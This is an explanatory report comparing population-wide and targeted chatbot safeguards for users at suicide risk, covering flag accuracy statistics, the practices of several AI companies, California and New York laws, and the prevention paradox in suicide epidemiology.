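# Population-wide and targeted safeguards for chatbot users in a mental health crisis

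## The two strategies and the numbers used to compare them

A company that runs an AI chatbot can protect users at risk of suicide in two broad ways. Population-wide measures, such as a reminder to take a break after a long session, apply to every user, whatever their risk. Targeted measures, such as showing a helpline number or alerting a relative, apply only to users whom a system identifies as at risk. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, use both kinds, so the practical questions are what everyone should get and how sure a company should be that someone is at risk before it does more for them.

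*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study that drew on Reddit posts and then surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that most had turned to a chatbot because they were afraid to tell a person, rather than because care was out of reach. They feared burdening someone they loved, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control. Respondents who had experienced suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to a plan) in the past year reported more harmful chatbot behavior and more reliance on the chatbot than the others did. The survey is small and relies on what people recall, but it points to a problem with targeted measures, some of which set off the consequences that these users came to a chatbot to avoid.

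Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten an email about sick leave and adds at the end, "sorry, I'm just tired of being a burden on everyone." She may only be ill and embarrassed, or she may be thinking about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, list the feeling of being a burden among the implicit signs of suicide risk. They add that the strongest predictors are earlier suicide attempts and self-injury, a history that most chatbots have no access to. The company therefore has to act on that one sentence and its context.

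The chatbot's operator could rely on the reply its model would give anybody. It could also add helpline numbers below that reply, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer who might then alert the user's family. Helpline numbers may not be enough if she is in danger. If she is only tired, they would briefly puzzle her, while a message to her mother could do much more harm, such as making her less willing to write honestly next time.

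### Reach and strength

Safeguards differ in reach, which is who receives them, and in strength, which is how far they change what those users can do or what happens to them. Users can freely ignore a light safeguard, but a strong one takes something away or starts something they cannot simply dismiss. Both population-wide and targeted safeguards can be light or strong.

| | Every user receives it | Only users whom a system flags receive it |
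|---|---|---|
| **Light** | A reminder to take a break in a long session | A banner with helpline numbers |
| **Strong** | A refusal, on every account, to give information that could help someone harm themselves | Human review, then an alert to a contact whom the user has chosen |

The break reminder is the simplest of these. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes "gentle reminders" that appear in long sessions, whether the user is programming or in despair.

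Refusal is a strong but less comfortable measure because the nurse, the novelist and the researcher lose their answer along with the person in danger. It still counts as population-wide because it depends on what someone requests and involves no judgment about the person asking.

The helpline banner on Claude.ai is a targeted safeguard, though it is the one people most often misclassify, because it is mild and many users see it. It is targeted because it depends on a flag, which is a system's decision that a conversation or user shows signs of suicide risk. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations, and the banner appears when the classifier detects a possible need. The banner leads to helpline numbers and similar contacts. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, users may also be offered a digital safety plan, a short personal plan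 for the moments when suicidal thoughts come up. A user whose danger the classifier misses gets no banner. The population-wide version would be helpline numbers printed permanently at the foot of every page.

Flags can also cover more than users in crisis. The detection Anthropic describes includes users who are worried about somebody else and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. That breadth is tolerable because a banner shown to a novelist by mistake is only a small inconvenience. If a company used the same trigger to alert relatives, it would alarm families when users were only writing fiction. A similar trigger can also lead to a stronger response. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's Gemini redirects to crisis results and does not continue the conversation when a prompt looks highly likely to concern self-harm or suicide.

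OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a strong, targeted safeguard. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they decide that it may be a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends a brief notification to the contact the user has named, by email, text message or in the app. The notification gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but includes no transcript. This is an escalation, meaning a step beyond the chatbot's own reply, as are human review on its own and a call to emergency services. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the measure doesn't reach anyone who has not named one, however clear the danger.

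### Universal, selective and indicated prevention

Prevention researchers use a three-level scheme that Robert Gordon proposed in 1983 and the US Institute of Medicine adapted for mental health in 1994. Universal prevention is the population-wide strategy, and the other two levels are forms of targeting. Selective prevention goes to groups with a higher average risk, whether or not a given member shows signs of trouble. Indicated prevention goes to individuals who already show signs. Much of the case for universal prevention comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who observed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk.

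Age is the clearest basis for selective measures on chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with stronger protections for teenagers, whether or not they are in distress. The company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Selective and indicated measures can also be combined. OpenAI gives teenagers more frequent break reminders during long sessions, which is a light selective measure. It also lets linked parents receive notifications when there are indications of potential self-harm, which is an indicated measure within a selective one.

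The indicated level requires a decision about what counts as a sign, and the clinical picture offers no clear cutoff. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that starts with non-suicidal self-injury (deliberate self-harm without intent to die) and continues through passive ideation, active ideation, planning, intent, preparatory behavior and an attempt. People move in both directions along it, sometimes within a single conversation. A flag reduces this to a yes or no at one moment, and a company that counts only planning and intent will find far fewer cases than one that also counts a passing wish to be dead.

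### How common the signs are

OpenAI published two estimates on October 27, 2025. Around 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. And 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message figure uses the wider definition and is still the smaller of the two, which looks odd until one remembers that a person who confides a plan on Tuesday may also send forty messages that week about recipes and homework. (OpenAI gave the same 0.15% for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is a separate estimate, although the company says its categories overlap.)

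Even this small share represents a lot of people. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* applied it to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI had announced earlier that month, which gives 1.2 million people a week. CTV News reported 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion in September. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people a week, but it may well have changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behavior changed, and the product now has 50% more weekly users than it did then.

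Figures from other companies do not provide the missing information. Anthropic found that 2.9% of free and Pro Claude.ai conversations were "affective", but this is a share of conversations rather than users, and most of the affective conversations were about interpersonal advice and coaching.

For comparison with the 0.15% figure, the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated for 2023 that about 5% of US adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 1.4% had made a plan and 0.6% had made an attempt. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted roughly 49,000 deaths by suicide in the United States that year, about 15 per 100,000 people, or 0.015%. For every death, about 30 adults reported an attempt and about 260 reported serious thoughts of suicide.

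The survey's 1.4% who made a plan cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, because the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figure covers a week. The survey counts a person who had one terrible week in March, while a weekly count misses her in the other 51. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that chatbot users are at a tenth of the usual risk. It would also be wrong to multiply 0.15% by 52, get 7.8%, and conclude that they are at more than five times the usual risk, because many of the same people are counted in multiple weeks and nobody outside the company knows how many.

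Survey interviewers ask everyone in their sample the same question, whereas OpenAI can count only what users choose to write and has to infer from the text whether they mean it. Its figure therefore leaves out someone who is planning suicide but uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets, and it might include a writer trying out a suicidal character's voice. The survey also covers only American adults, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers.

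OpenAI's figures do not include suicide attempts or deaths. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. His "high risk" is a clinical judgment that does not match OpenAI's category, so his ratio cannot be applied to OpenAI's figures. By his estimate, though, even among people clinicians judge to be at high risk, most do not die by suicide in that period.

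### The example service

The worked calculations in the rest of this report use an invented chatbot, the example service, with 100 million weekly users. In any week, 0.15% of them (the base rate) show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These 150,000 people are the true cases, and the other 99,850,000 are non-cases.

A true case here is a person whose conversations would show those signs to a careful clinician. Such a person may never attempt suicide. The non-cases are not all safe, because they include people with a passing wish to be dead and people in real danger who have written nothing about it.

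OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on its estimates. In the example service, even a tool that finds all 150,000 cases and wrongly includes only one in every 2,000 non-cases would add about 50,000 people to the count. The service would then report a base rate of 0.20% instead of 0.15%.

### Measuring a flag and measuring a benefit

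The example service needs to know how often a flag is right before relying on it. Suppose clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 users, chosen so that 100 are true cases, and the service then runs its detection system on the same users. These counts are invented.

| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

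Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases, here 80 of 125, or 64%. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation cares most about positive predictive value, because it is the chance that the user is a true case. A user in danger depends on sensitivity, because it is the chance that the system will flag them.

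Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, so adding more non-cases to the sample would not in itself change them. Positive predictive value comes from the top row, which combines the columns, so it depends on the base rate. The base rate in this test is 10% because the service chose the sample that way. Among its real users the base rate is 0.15%, so the positive predictive value would fall below 64%. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and keeping recall useful means accepting some false positives.

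None of these numbers measures whether the response to a flag helps users. Trials of preventive measures often report the effect as a relative risk, which is the risk with the measure divided by the risk without it. If 12 of every 10,000 users attempt suicide in a year without a measure and 10 of every 10,000 do with it, the relative risk is 10 divided by 12, or 0.83, which means 17% fewer attempts.

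In a group at much higher risk, the numbers might be 1,200 and 1,000 attempts per 10,000 people. The relative risk is again 0.83, but the measure prevents 200 attempts per 10,000 people instead of two. A relative risk is therefore of little use for comparing a measure for everyone with a measure for a few without the number of people in each group and their starting risk. The low-risk result is also much harder to establish. With 10,000 users in each arm of a trial, a difference between 12 attempts and 10 could easily be chance, and the trial would need vastly more people to show whether the measure worked.

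## Safeguards now in use and who receives them

The large chatbots now have similar safeguards for ordinary users. Their developers train the models to respond to distress with care and to withhold information that could help someone harm themselves, and most show crisis resources, such as helpline numbers, when a conversation looks dangerous. The companies differ much more in how they treat teenagers and in whether anyone outside the conversation learns that a user may be at risk.

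The table sorts these safeguards by reach and strength. Besides ChatGPT and Claude, it covers Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok, and Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. The information on Character.AI dates from late 2025, and that on Grok comes from policies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in February 2026. A chatbot missing from a row may still have the safeguard, because companies do not document everything they do.

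| Safeguard | Who receives it | Strength | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies trained for distress | Every user | Light | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |
| Refusal of information on methods | Every user | Strong | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini; Grok by written policy |
| Break reminders | Every user in a long session | Light | ChatGPT; on Claude, only users who switch them on |
| Restricted version or no access | Users who are, or seem to be, under 18 | Strong | ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI; Claude closes the account |
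| Crisis resources | Flagged users | Light | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini; Grok inconsistently |
| Rerouting to another model | Flagged users | In between | ChatGPT |
| Alert to a parent | Flagged teenagers | Strong | ChatGPT, if the accounts are linked; Meta AI |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Flagged adults who have set it up | Strong | ChatGPT |

### What every user receives

The way the model has learned to reply reaches more users than any other safeguard, though they rarely notice it. Anthropic shapes Claude's replies partly through a system prompt, instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. It also uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for appropriate answers. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians supported that work, for example by writing ideal answers or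 rating the model's answers.

In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated grading rated its October 2025 model 91% compliant with the behavior the company wanted, compared with 77% for the version released that August. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of its longer test conversations. Both companies have released newer models since, and failure rates on hard cases don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

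Safeguards trained into a model apply wherever people use it, but those in a system prompt apply only in the product that contains the prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic found that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become somewhat worse at discussing suicide and self-harm, and it largely addressed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. People who use the same models through another company's app would not benefit from that change unless that company wrote similar instructions. A system prompt safeguard for "every user" therefore covers only the users of one product, which can be a much smaller group than everyone who talks to the model.

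ChatGPT's refusals to give information about methods are now partly targeted, so two people who ask the same question can receive different answers if one of them recently wrote something worrying. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks harmless by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, which may have appeared in a different conversation. A separate model therefore writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only in rare cases of serious concern.

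OpenAI reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm scenarios improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gives no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model still fails. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistaken one could still lead ChatGPT to give someone unnecessarily cautious responses. In ordinary conversations, testers showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

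Break reminders are simpler, but they differ between products. ChatGPT shows them without the user asking, while Claude's are off until the user turns them on. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude's reminders in July 2026, alongside a tool for looking back on one's own use. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose an amount of daily time, after which Claude shows a reminder that they can snooze or dismiss. They can also set quiet hours, during which Claude reminds them that they meant to be doing something else and then lets them continue. A reminder that people must request will mostly reach those who already worry about how much they use the product. Finding out whether reminders help anyone at risk requires trials.

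### Protections that depend on age

ChatGPT uses age prediction, an automated estimate of whether an account belongs to someone under 18, to identify which users to treat as teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate may use the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. It can also change later, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may be switched to ChatGPT for Teens.

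That adult receives an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI doesn't receive the selfie or the ID, and it stops predicting the user's age after verification. People moved to the teen version by an age prediction can stay there without verifying their age, unless OpenAI sends them a separate notice requiring it.

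Like a suicide flag, age prediction infers something about a person from their behavior and changes the product in response. But it is a selective measure, and much of what it changes is not directly connected with suicide. For instance, the teen version reduces graphic violence, romantic role-play and content that promotes extreme beauty standards. Age prediction's errors, and who they affect, raise questions of fairness.

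Claude has no version for teenagers. Users must affirm that they are 18 or over, and if someone mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review. If Anthropic confirms that the user is a minor, it disables the account. This protects teenagers from any harm the chatbot might do, but a 16-year-old who mentions her age while describing suicidal thoughts could lose access to the chatbot she was confiding in.

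Character.AI excluded minors more gradually. In late 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit to zero by November 25 while planning a different service for them. Google lets minors use Gemini but restricts how it behaves with them. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) lists protections against Gemini acting as a companion, claiming to be human or using language that simulates intimacy. All three approaches are strong selective measures, but they rest on different views of the danger. Google treats a certain style of conversation as the problem, whereas Anthropic and Character.AI do not let minors chat at all.

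### What a flag changes inside the conversation

For most flagged users, the only visible consequence is an offer of help. On Claude.ai, the offer appears in a banner that they can dismiss, and Anthropic does not show it again for about two hours after it appears. This prevents repeated interruptions for someone writing a sad novel, for example. But if a user dismisses the banner and becomes more desperate half an hour later, only Claude's reply can suggest a helpline again. Anthropic promises that using or ignoring the resources does not affect the user's account, and it sends nothing about the user to the helplines or to Koko, the nonprofit that provides the safety plan.

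Since April 2026, Google's Gemini has, by contrast, kept a crisis-line option visible for the rest of a conversation once the user shows signs of a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. The user can call, text or chat with the line from a simplified interface, and Google designs Gemini's replies within it to encourage people to seek help. If a conversation instead suggests a need for mental health information, Gemini shows a module headed "Help is available". In Jones Bell and Richardson's description, the conversation therefore continues, whereas under the policy that Saltz and Leibowicz recorded in February, Gemini redirected users to crisis results and stopped there.

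That change addresses a criticism clinicians make of many chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending a conversation and displaying a phone number may not be adequate support, and that cutting off a person in crisis may be harmful. They contrast this with a "warm handoff", in which a provider personally connects someone to the next level of care, and cite research that found warm handoffs more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A one-touch call button makes it easier to reach a person, but unlike a warm handoff, it leaves the user to start the call.

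xAI forbids Grok to promote or facilitate harm to a user's own life, but by early 2026 Grok was reported to share crisis resources inconsistently. Meta supplies software developers with Llama Guard, a model that classifies content about suicide and self-harm. Developers can then block that content, show a banner, or do neither, so the protection users get in an app built on Meta's models depends on what its developer switched on.

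Rerouting changes which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before replying. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that, according to the company, these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. Rerouting falls between the light and strong safeguards because the user does not choose it, but the conversation continues and nobody else learns of it. If a user is flagged by mistake, the harm is small, perhaps a slower answer or a change of tone.

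### Alerts to parents

OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. To use the controls, a parent and a teenager must link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, safety notifications are then on by default, and specially trained reviewers assess a concern about self-harm before OpenAI notifies the parent. The notification briefly describes the type of concern and gives some advice, but includes no transcript. Linking accounts does not give the parent access to the teenager's conversations.

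The alerts now also cover behavior that may be associated with disordered eating. If OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence, it may also notify the parent. Parents can also set quiet hours, which, unlike Claude's, lock the teenager out of ChatGPT.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, although the parent receives a notice if the teenager does so. The link and its alerts also end when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, and no adult equivalent replaces them unless the user sets one up. If ChatGPT mistook a linked 17-year-old for an adult, the teenager could therefore get the wrong version of the product and also lose the alerts to a parent, the only person OpenAI would have told about a risk.

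The number of families using the alerts is unknown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no figures. A teenager must agree to link accounts, which seems least likely in families where talking is already difficult.

Meta announced its own alerts on July 16, 2026. They tell parents when a teenager's conversations with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide. *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the alerts came with expanded protections and emergency response features. *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm* (Moon, 2026) reported that the alerts had already rolled out. Google has nothing comparable in use. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported in November that Google appeared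 to be building such alerts, but companies do not always release features that journalists find in unfinished software.

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred users at risk of suicide or self-harm to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not do so out of respect for users' privacy. It did allow referrals when reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Anthropic's published protocol covers concerns that reach the company by other routes, such as a report from a worried acquaintance. Staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is, but Anthropic does not list the actions they may take.

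### Trusted Contact, step by step

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched on May 7, 2026, extends alerts to adults. Among these chatbots' safeguards for adults, it is the most interventionist and requires users to do the most beforehand. OpenAI and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the process as follows.

1. An adult opens the settings of a personal account and names one other adult, giving an email address and, if possible, a phone number. Accounts in business and university workspaces do not have the feature.
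2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept it. If they decline or let it expire, the user can choose somebody else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
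5. Trained reviewers then assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives the brief notification, which also warns that the system may have misread the conversation.

The order of the steps gives the user unusual protection. OpenAI promises that no reviewer will see the conversation under this feature and no alert will go out unless the user is notified first. The notice gives her a chance to reach out to the contact herself, which may be much easier to bear than having a company do it if she is afraid of setting off consequences she cannot control. But it also gives her time to remove the contact, or to persuade the contact that nothing is wrong, before any alert arrives.

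OpenAI aims to complete human review within an hour, which is quick for such a review but slow for an emergency. It does not guarantee this time, and it states that Trusted Contact is not a crisis response system. The contact may also be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI reminds contacts in the message that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, which is fair to them but leaves nobody in the process with that responsibility.

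The biggest limit is that most of this happens only if the user set it up beforehand. In September 2026, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how people would find out about Trusted Contact. She wrote in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that neither she nor her editor, both ChatGPT users, had ever been told about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then created an account, and the sign-up process did not mention the feature. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode. That may explain the wrong answer, but such an answer could still mislead users.

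These accounts come from a handful of people, not a survey, but OpenAI did not contradict them. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. She said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. At that point, the user still has to find the settings, choose a person and wait for them to accept, which could take a week.

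Adoption limits how many people the feature can cover, however well detection works. Suppose 5% of the example service's users have a contact who has accepted, and people at risk are as likely as anyone else to have one. Of the 150,000 true cases in a week, 7,500 would have a contact, and the other 142,500 could not trigger an alert. If the system flags 80% of the 7,500, a human reviewer would see 6,000.

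The assumption that people at risk sign up as often as others could be wrong in either direction. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that members of her peer support groups had asked for something like Trusted Contact, which they could set up while thinking clearly. Those members already talk to others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* also describes this fear. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have someone to tell.

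Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University suggested offering it to all users before any emergency. This would combine the population-wide and targeted strategies, because everyone would receive the invitation but only flagged users would trigger an alert. The invitation would take most people a few seconds at sign-up, and it would avoid raising the subject for the first time with someone in distress.

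### What the law requires

California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots require much less than the most cautious companies already do. Both laws give operators some duties toward users in general and others toward users who have shown a sign of risk.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations, a definition loose enough that it might include general-purpose assistants. An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it is not one. These duties apply regardless of the user's risk.

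As a targeted safeguard, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the protocol to include a notification that directs users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. That trigger is wider than the "planning or intent" behind OpenAI's 0.15% figure. On a plain reading, it includes a user who mentions a passing wish to be dead, so a company that shows helplines only to people with a plan would be taking a legal risk as well as a clinical one. The law does not require stronger responses, such as human review or an alert to a relative, and leaves those to the company.

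Minors receive an additional protection whether or not they show signs of distress. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, remind the user of this and suggest a break. The reminder must be on by default, so a setting like Claude's, which users have to switch on, would not satisfy the rule for a service that admits minors. Because the rule applies only when the operator knows a user is a minor, it covers fewer users if the operator never asks about age. An operator that estimates age must consider whether an estimate counts as knowledge.

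New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to remind users of every age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The reminder does not have to suggest a break. After a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, the operator's protocol must refer them to crisis services, much as in California.

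New York's definition of a companion chatbot is narrower in one respect, since it describes a system that asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, remembers earlier interactions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A California State Assembly committee analysis of a later bill, AB 1988, recommended adopting this definition. The choice would matter to a company whose assistant answers personal questions but never asks any unprompted.

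China's internet regulator proposed much stronger duties in its draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Providers would have to prompt any user to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. OpenAI alerts a contact for adults who have volunteered for it, but the draft would have made this compulsory for everyone who spoke openly, including people who had turned to a chatbot because they did not want their family to know. These were draft terms, so a company that operates in China needs to check them against the rules in force.

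California will also require operators to file annual reports starting July 1, 2027 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), which may eventually answer some of the questions that companies have left open. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous year, and the state's public health department (CDPH) plans to use the data to make further policy recommendations. The referral counts will show how often companies displayed a helpline number, but not whether anyone called it or whether the call helped.

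## Finding where the harm arises: the prevention paradox

The referral counts that California will collect cover only the users whom a company's system flags, so they don't measure how many suicide attempts happen among everyone else. If most attempts are by users who never trigger a flag, even an excellent response to flags won't prevent most attempts.

### Rose's argument

Geoffrey Rose worked on heart disease, which doctors tried to prevent by finding and treating people with high blood pressure or high cholesterol. He argued that risk rises gradually with these measurements, with no natural line between safe and dangerous. Most people are in the middle of the range, where each has a modest risk, but there are so many of them that together they can have more heart attacks than the few people at the top. Rose made this case in a 1981 article on cardiovascular disease and then more broadly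 in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985).

His clearest figures concern Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and therefore 51% of the babies with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times that risk but only 13% of the babies with the condition, because few women gave birth at that age.

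Rose contrasted a "high-risk" strategy, which finds susceptible people and protects them, with a population strategy, which lowers the average risk by lowering everyone's a little. He calculated from a long-running American heart study that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. A measure like this can do a lot for a population but very little for each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Seat belts are another example, because most people who wear one all their lives never need it.

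The paradox gives people little personal reason to cooperate. It also means that a tiny harm can cancel the benefit, because everyone is exposed to the harm. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seemed to kill more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Rose was therefore willing to presume that removing a harmful exposure, such as smoking, was safe, but he wanted people who proposed adding something protective, such as a drug, to prove that it was safe.

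Rose still wanted doctors to treat people at high risk. He thought the high-risk strategy suited the individual, motivated both patient and doctor, and used scarce resources well. He considered it a stopgap until someone could control the underlying causes, and he expected many diseases to need both strategies for a long time.

### The arithmetic, worked twice

Whether low-risk people produce most of the cases depends on the size of each group and the risk within it:

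**Share of cases from the low-risk group = (low-risk people × their risk) ÷ all cases**

All cases here means the low-risk group's cases plus the high-risk group's, each calculated in the same way.

In *Preventing suicide* (1998), the psychiatrist Stephen Rosenman imagined a population of 100,000 in which 500 people have a 10% risk of dying by suicide over ten years and the other 99,500 have a 0.1% risk. The high-risk group would account for 50 deaths and the low-risk group for about 100, so a program for only the high-risk group would miss about two-thirds of the deaths.

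Real data can give the opposite result. *Can life events predict first-time suicide attempts?* (Christoffersen and Khan, 2024) followed about 300,000 people born in Denmark between 1980 and 1985 from age 15 to 29. About 4.5% of them, roughly 13,500 people, made a first suicide attempt. The study used official registers to identify a high-risk group of just under 12% of the population that accounted for two thirds of those attempts. In round numbers, 36,000 high-risk people made 9,000 first attempts, a risk of 25%, and the other 264,000 made 4,500, a risk of 1.7%. The low-risk share is therefore 33%.

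The same answers come from comparing two ratios. Low-risk people produce most of the cases unless the high-risk group's risk, as a multiple of theirs, is greater than the number of low-risk people per high-risk person. Rosenman's high-risk people had 100 times the risk of the others but were outnumbered 199 to 1, so they produced a minority of the deaths. The Danish group had about 15 times the risk of the others and was outnumbered seven to one, so it produced most of the cases.

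An earlier study of the same Danish cohort seemed to support Rose. Christoffersen (2018), in *Is the Prevention Paradox Useful in Suicide Prevention Theory and Strategies?*, asked whether a group smaller than 5% of the population could contain every suicide attempt. He found such a group difficult to identify and suggested that population-based strategies might do more good. In 2024, he and Khan described their result as contrary to the paradox, but the two papers ask different questions. Hardly any risk factor could pass the 2018 test, since a single attempt outside the group would fail it. The 2024 paper allowed a group more than twice as large and asked only where most attempts came from. A third of attempts still fell outside that group, and the paper recommends universal, targeted and indicated prevention together.

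### Why the answer depends on what can be observed

The choice of cutoff matters just as much in American health records. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) covered almost 3 million patients in seven health systems. The researchers' statistical models gave each visit a risk score based on up to five years of records, including earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and answers to depression questionnaires. They built the models on 65% of the visits and tested them on the rest, using suicide attempts and suicide deaths in the following 90 days. The table adds up the results for visits to mental health specialists.

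| Visits counted as high-risk | Share of later attempts | Share of later suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 16% | 23% |
| Top 5% | 43% | 48% |
| Top 10% | 58% | 64% |
| Top 25% | 79% | 80% |

With the cutoff at 5%, most attempts follow visits that the model rated as lower-risk, so the paradox holds. Raising the cutoff to 10% means that most attempts follow high-risk visits, so the paradox no longer holds, even though the patients are the same in both rows. A statement such as "most suicides occur among low-risk people" therefore means little without the size of the high-risk group and the information used to choose it. It also doesn't show how often a high-risk label is right. Only 5.4% of the patients in the top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days.

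Actual systems fall somewhere between foreseeing every attempt, which would put all the cases in the high-risk group, and knowing nothing, which would mean treating everyone alike. The health systems in this study had unusually good information, but only about people already in care. According to the paper, about half of the people who die by suicide received a mental health diagnosis or treatment in the previous year. Even if the model worked equally well for all of them, its top 5% would contain only about a quarter of all suicide deaths.

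Risk looks less concentrated when the only evidence is what people say about themselves. In earlier research by the same team, 6% of patients reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of days, and they accounted for 35% of suicide attempts and deaths. A third of the attempts and deaths occurred among patients who had reported no such thoughts. This should concern chatbot companies, because they usually know little about users beyond what users tell them.

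Direct questions may help predict who will attempt suicide, at least in a clinic. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022) combined emergency department patients' health records with 20 self-reported items. The 28.7% of patients with the highest predicted risk made 64.8% of the attempts in the following month, while the lower-risk half made 6.4%. A chatbot rarely asks anyone such a set of questions, though it may have months of a person's own words, which no clinic has.

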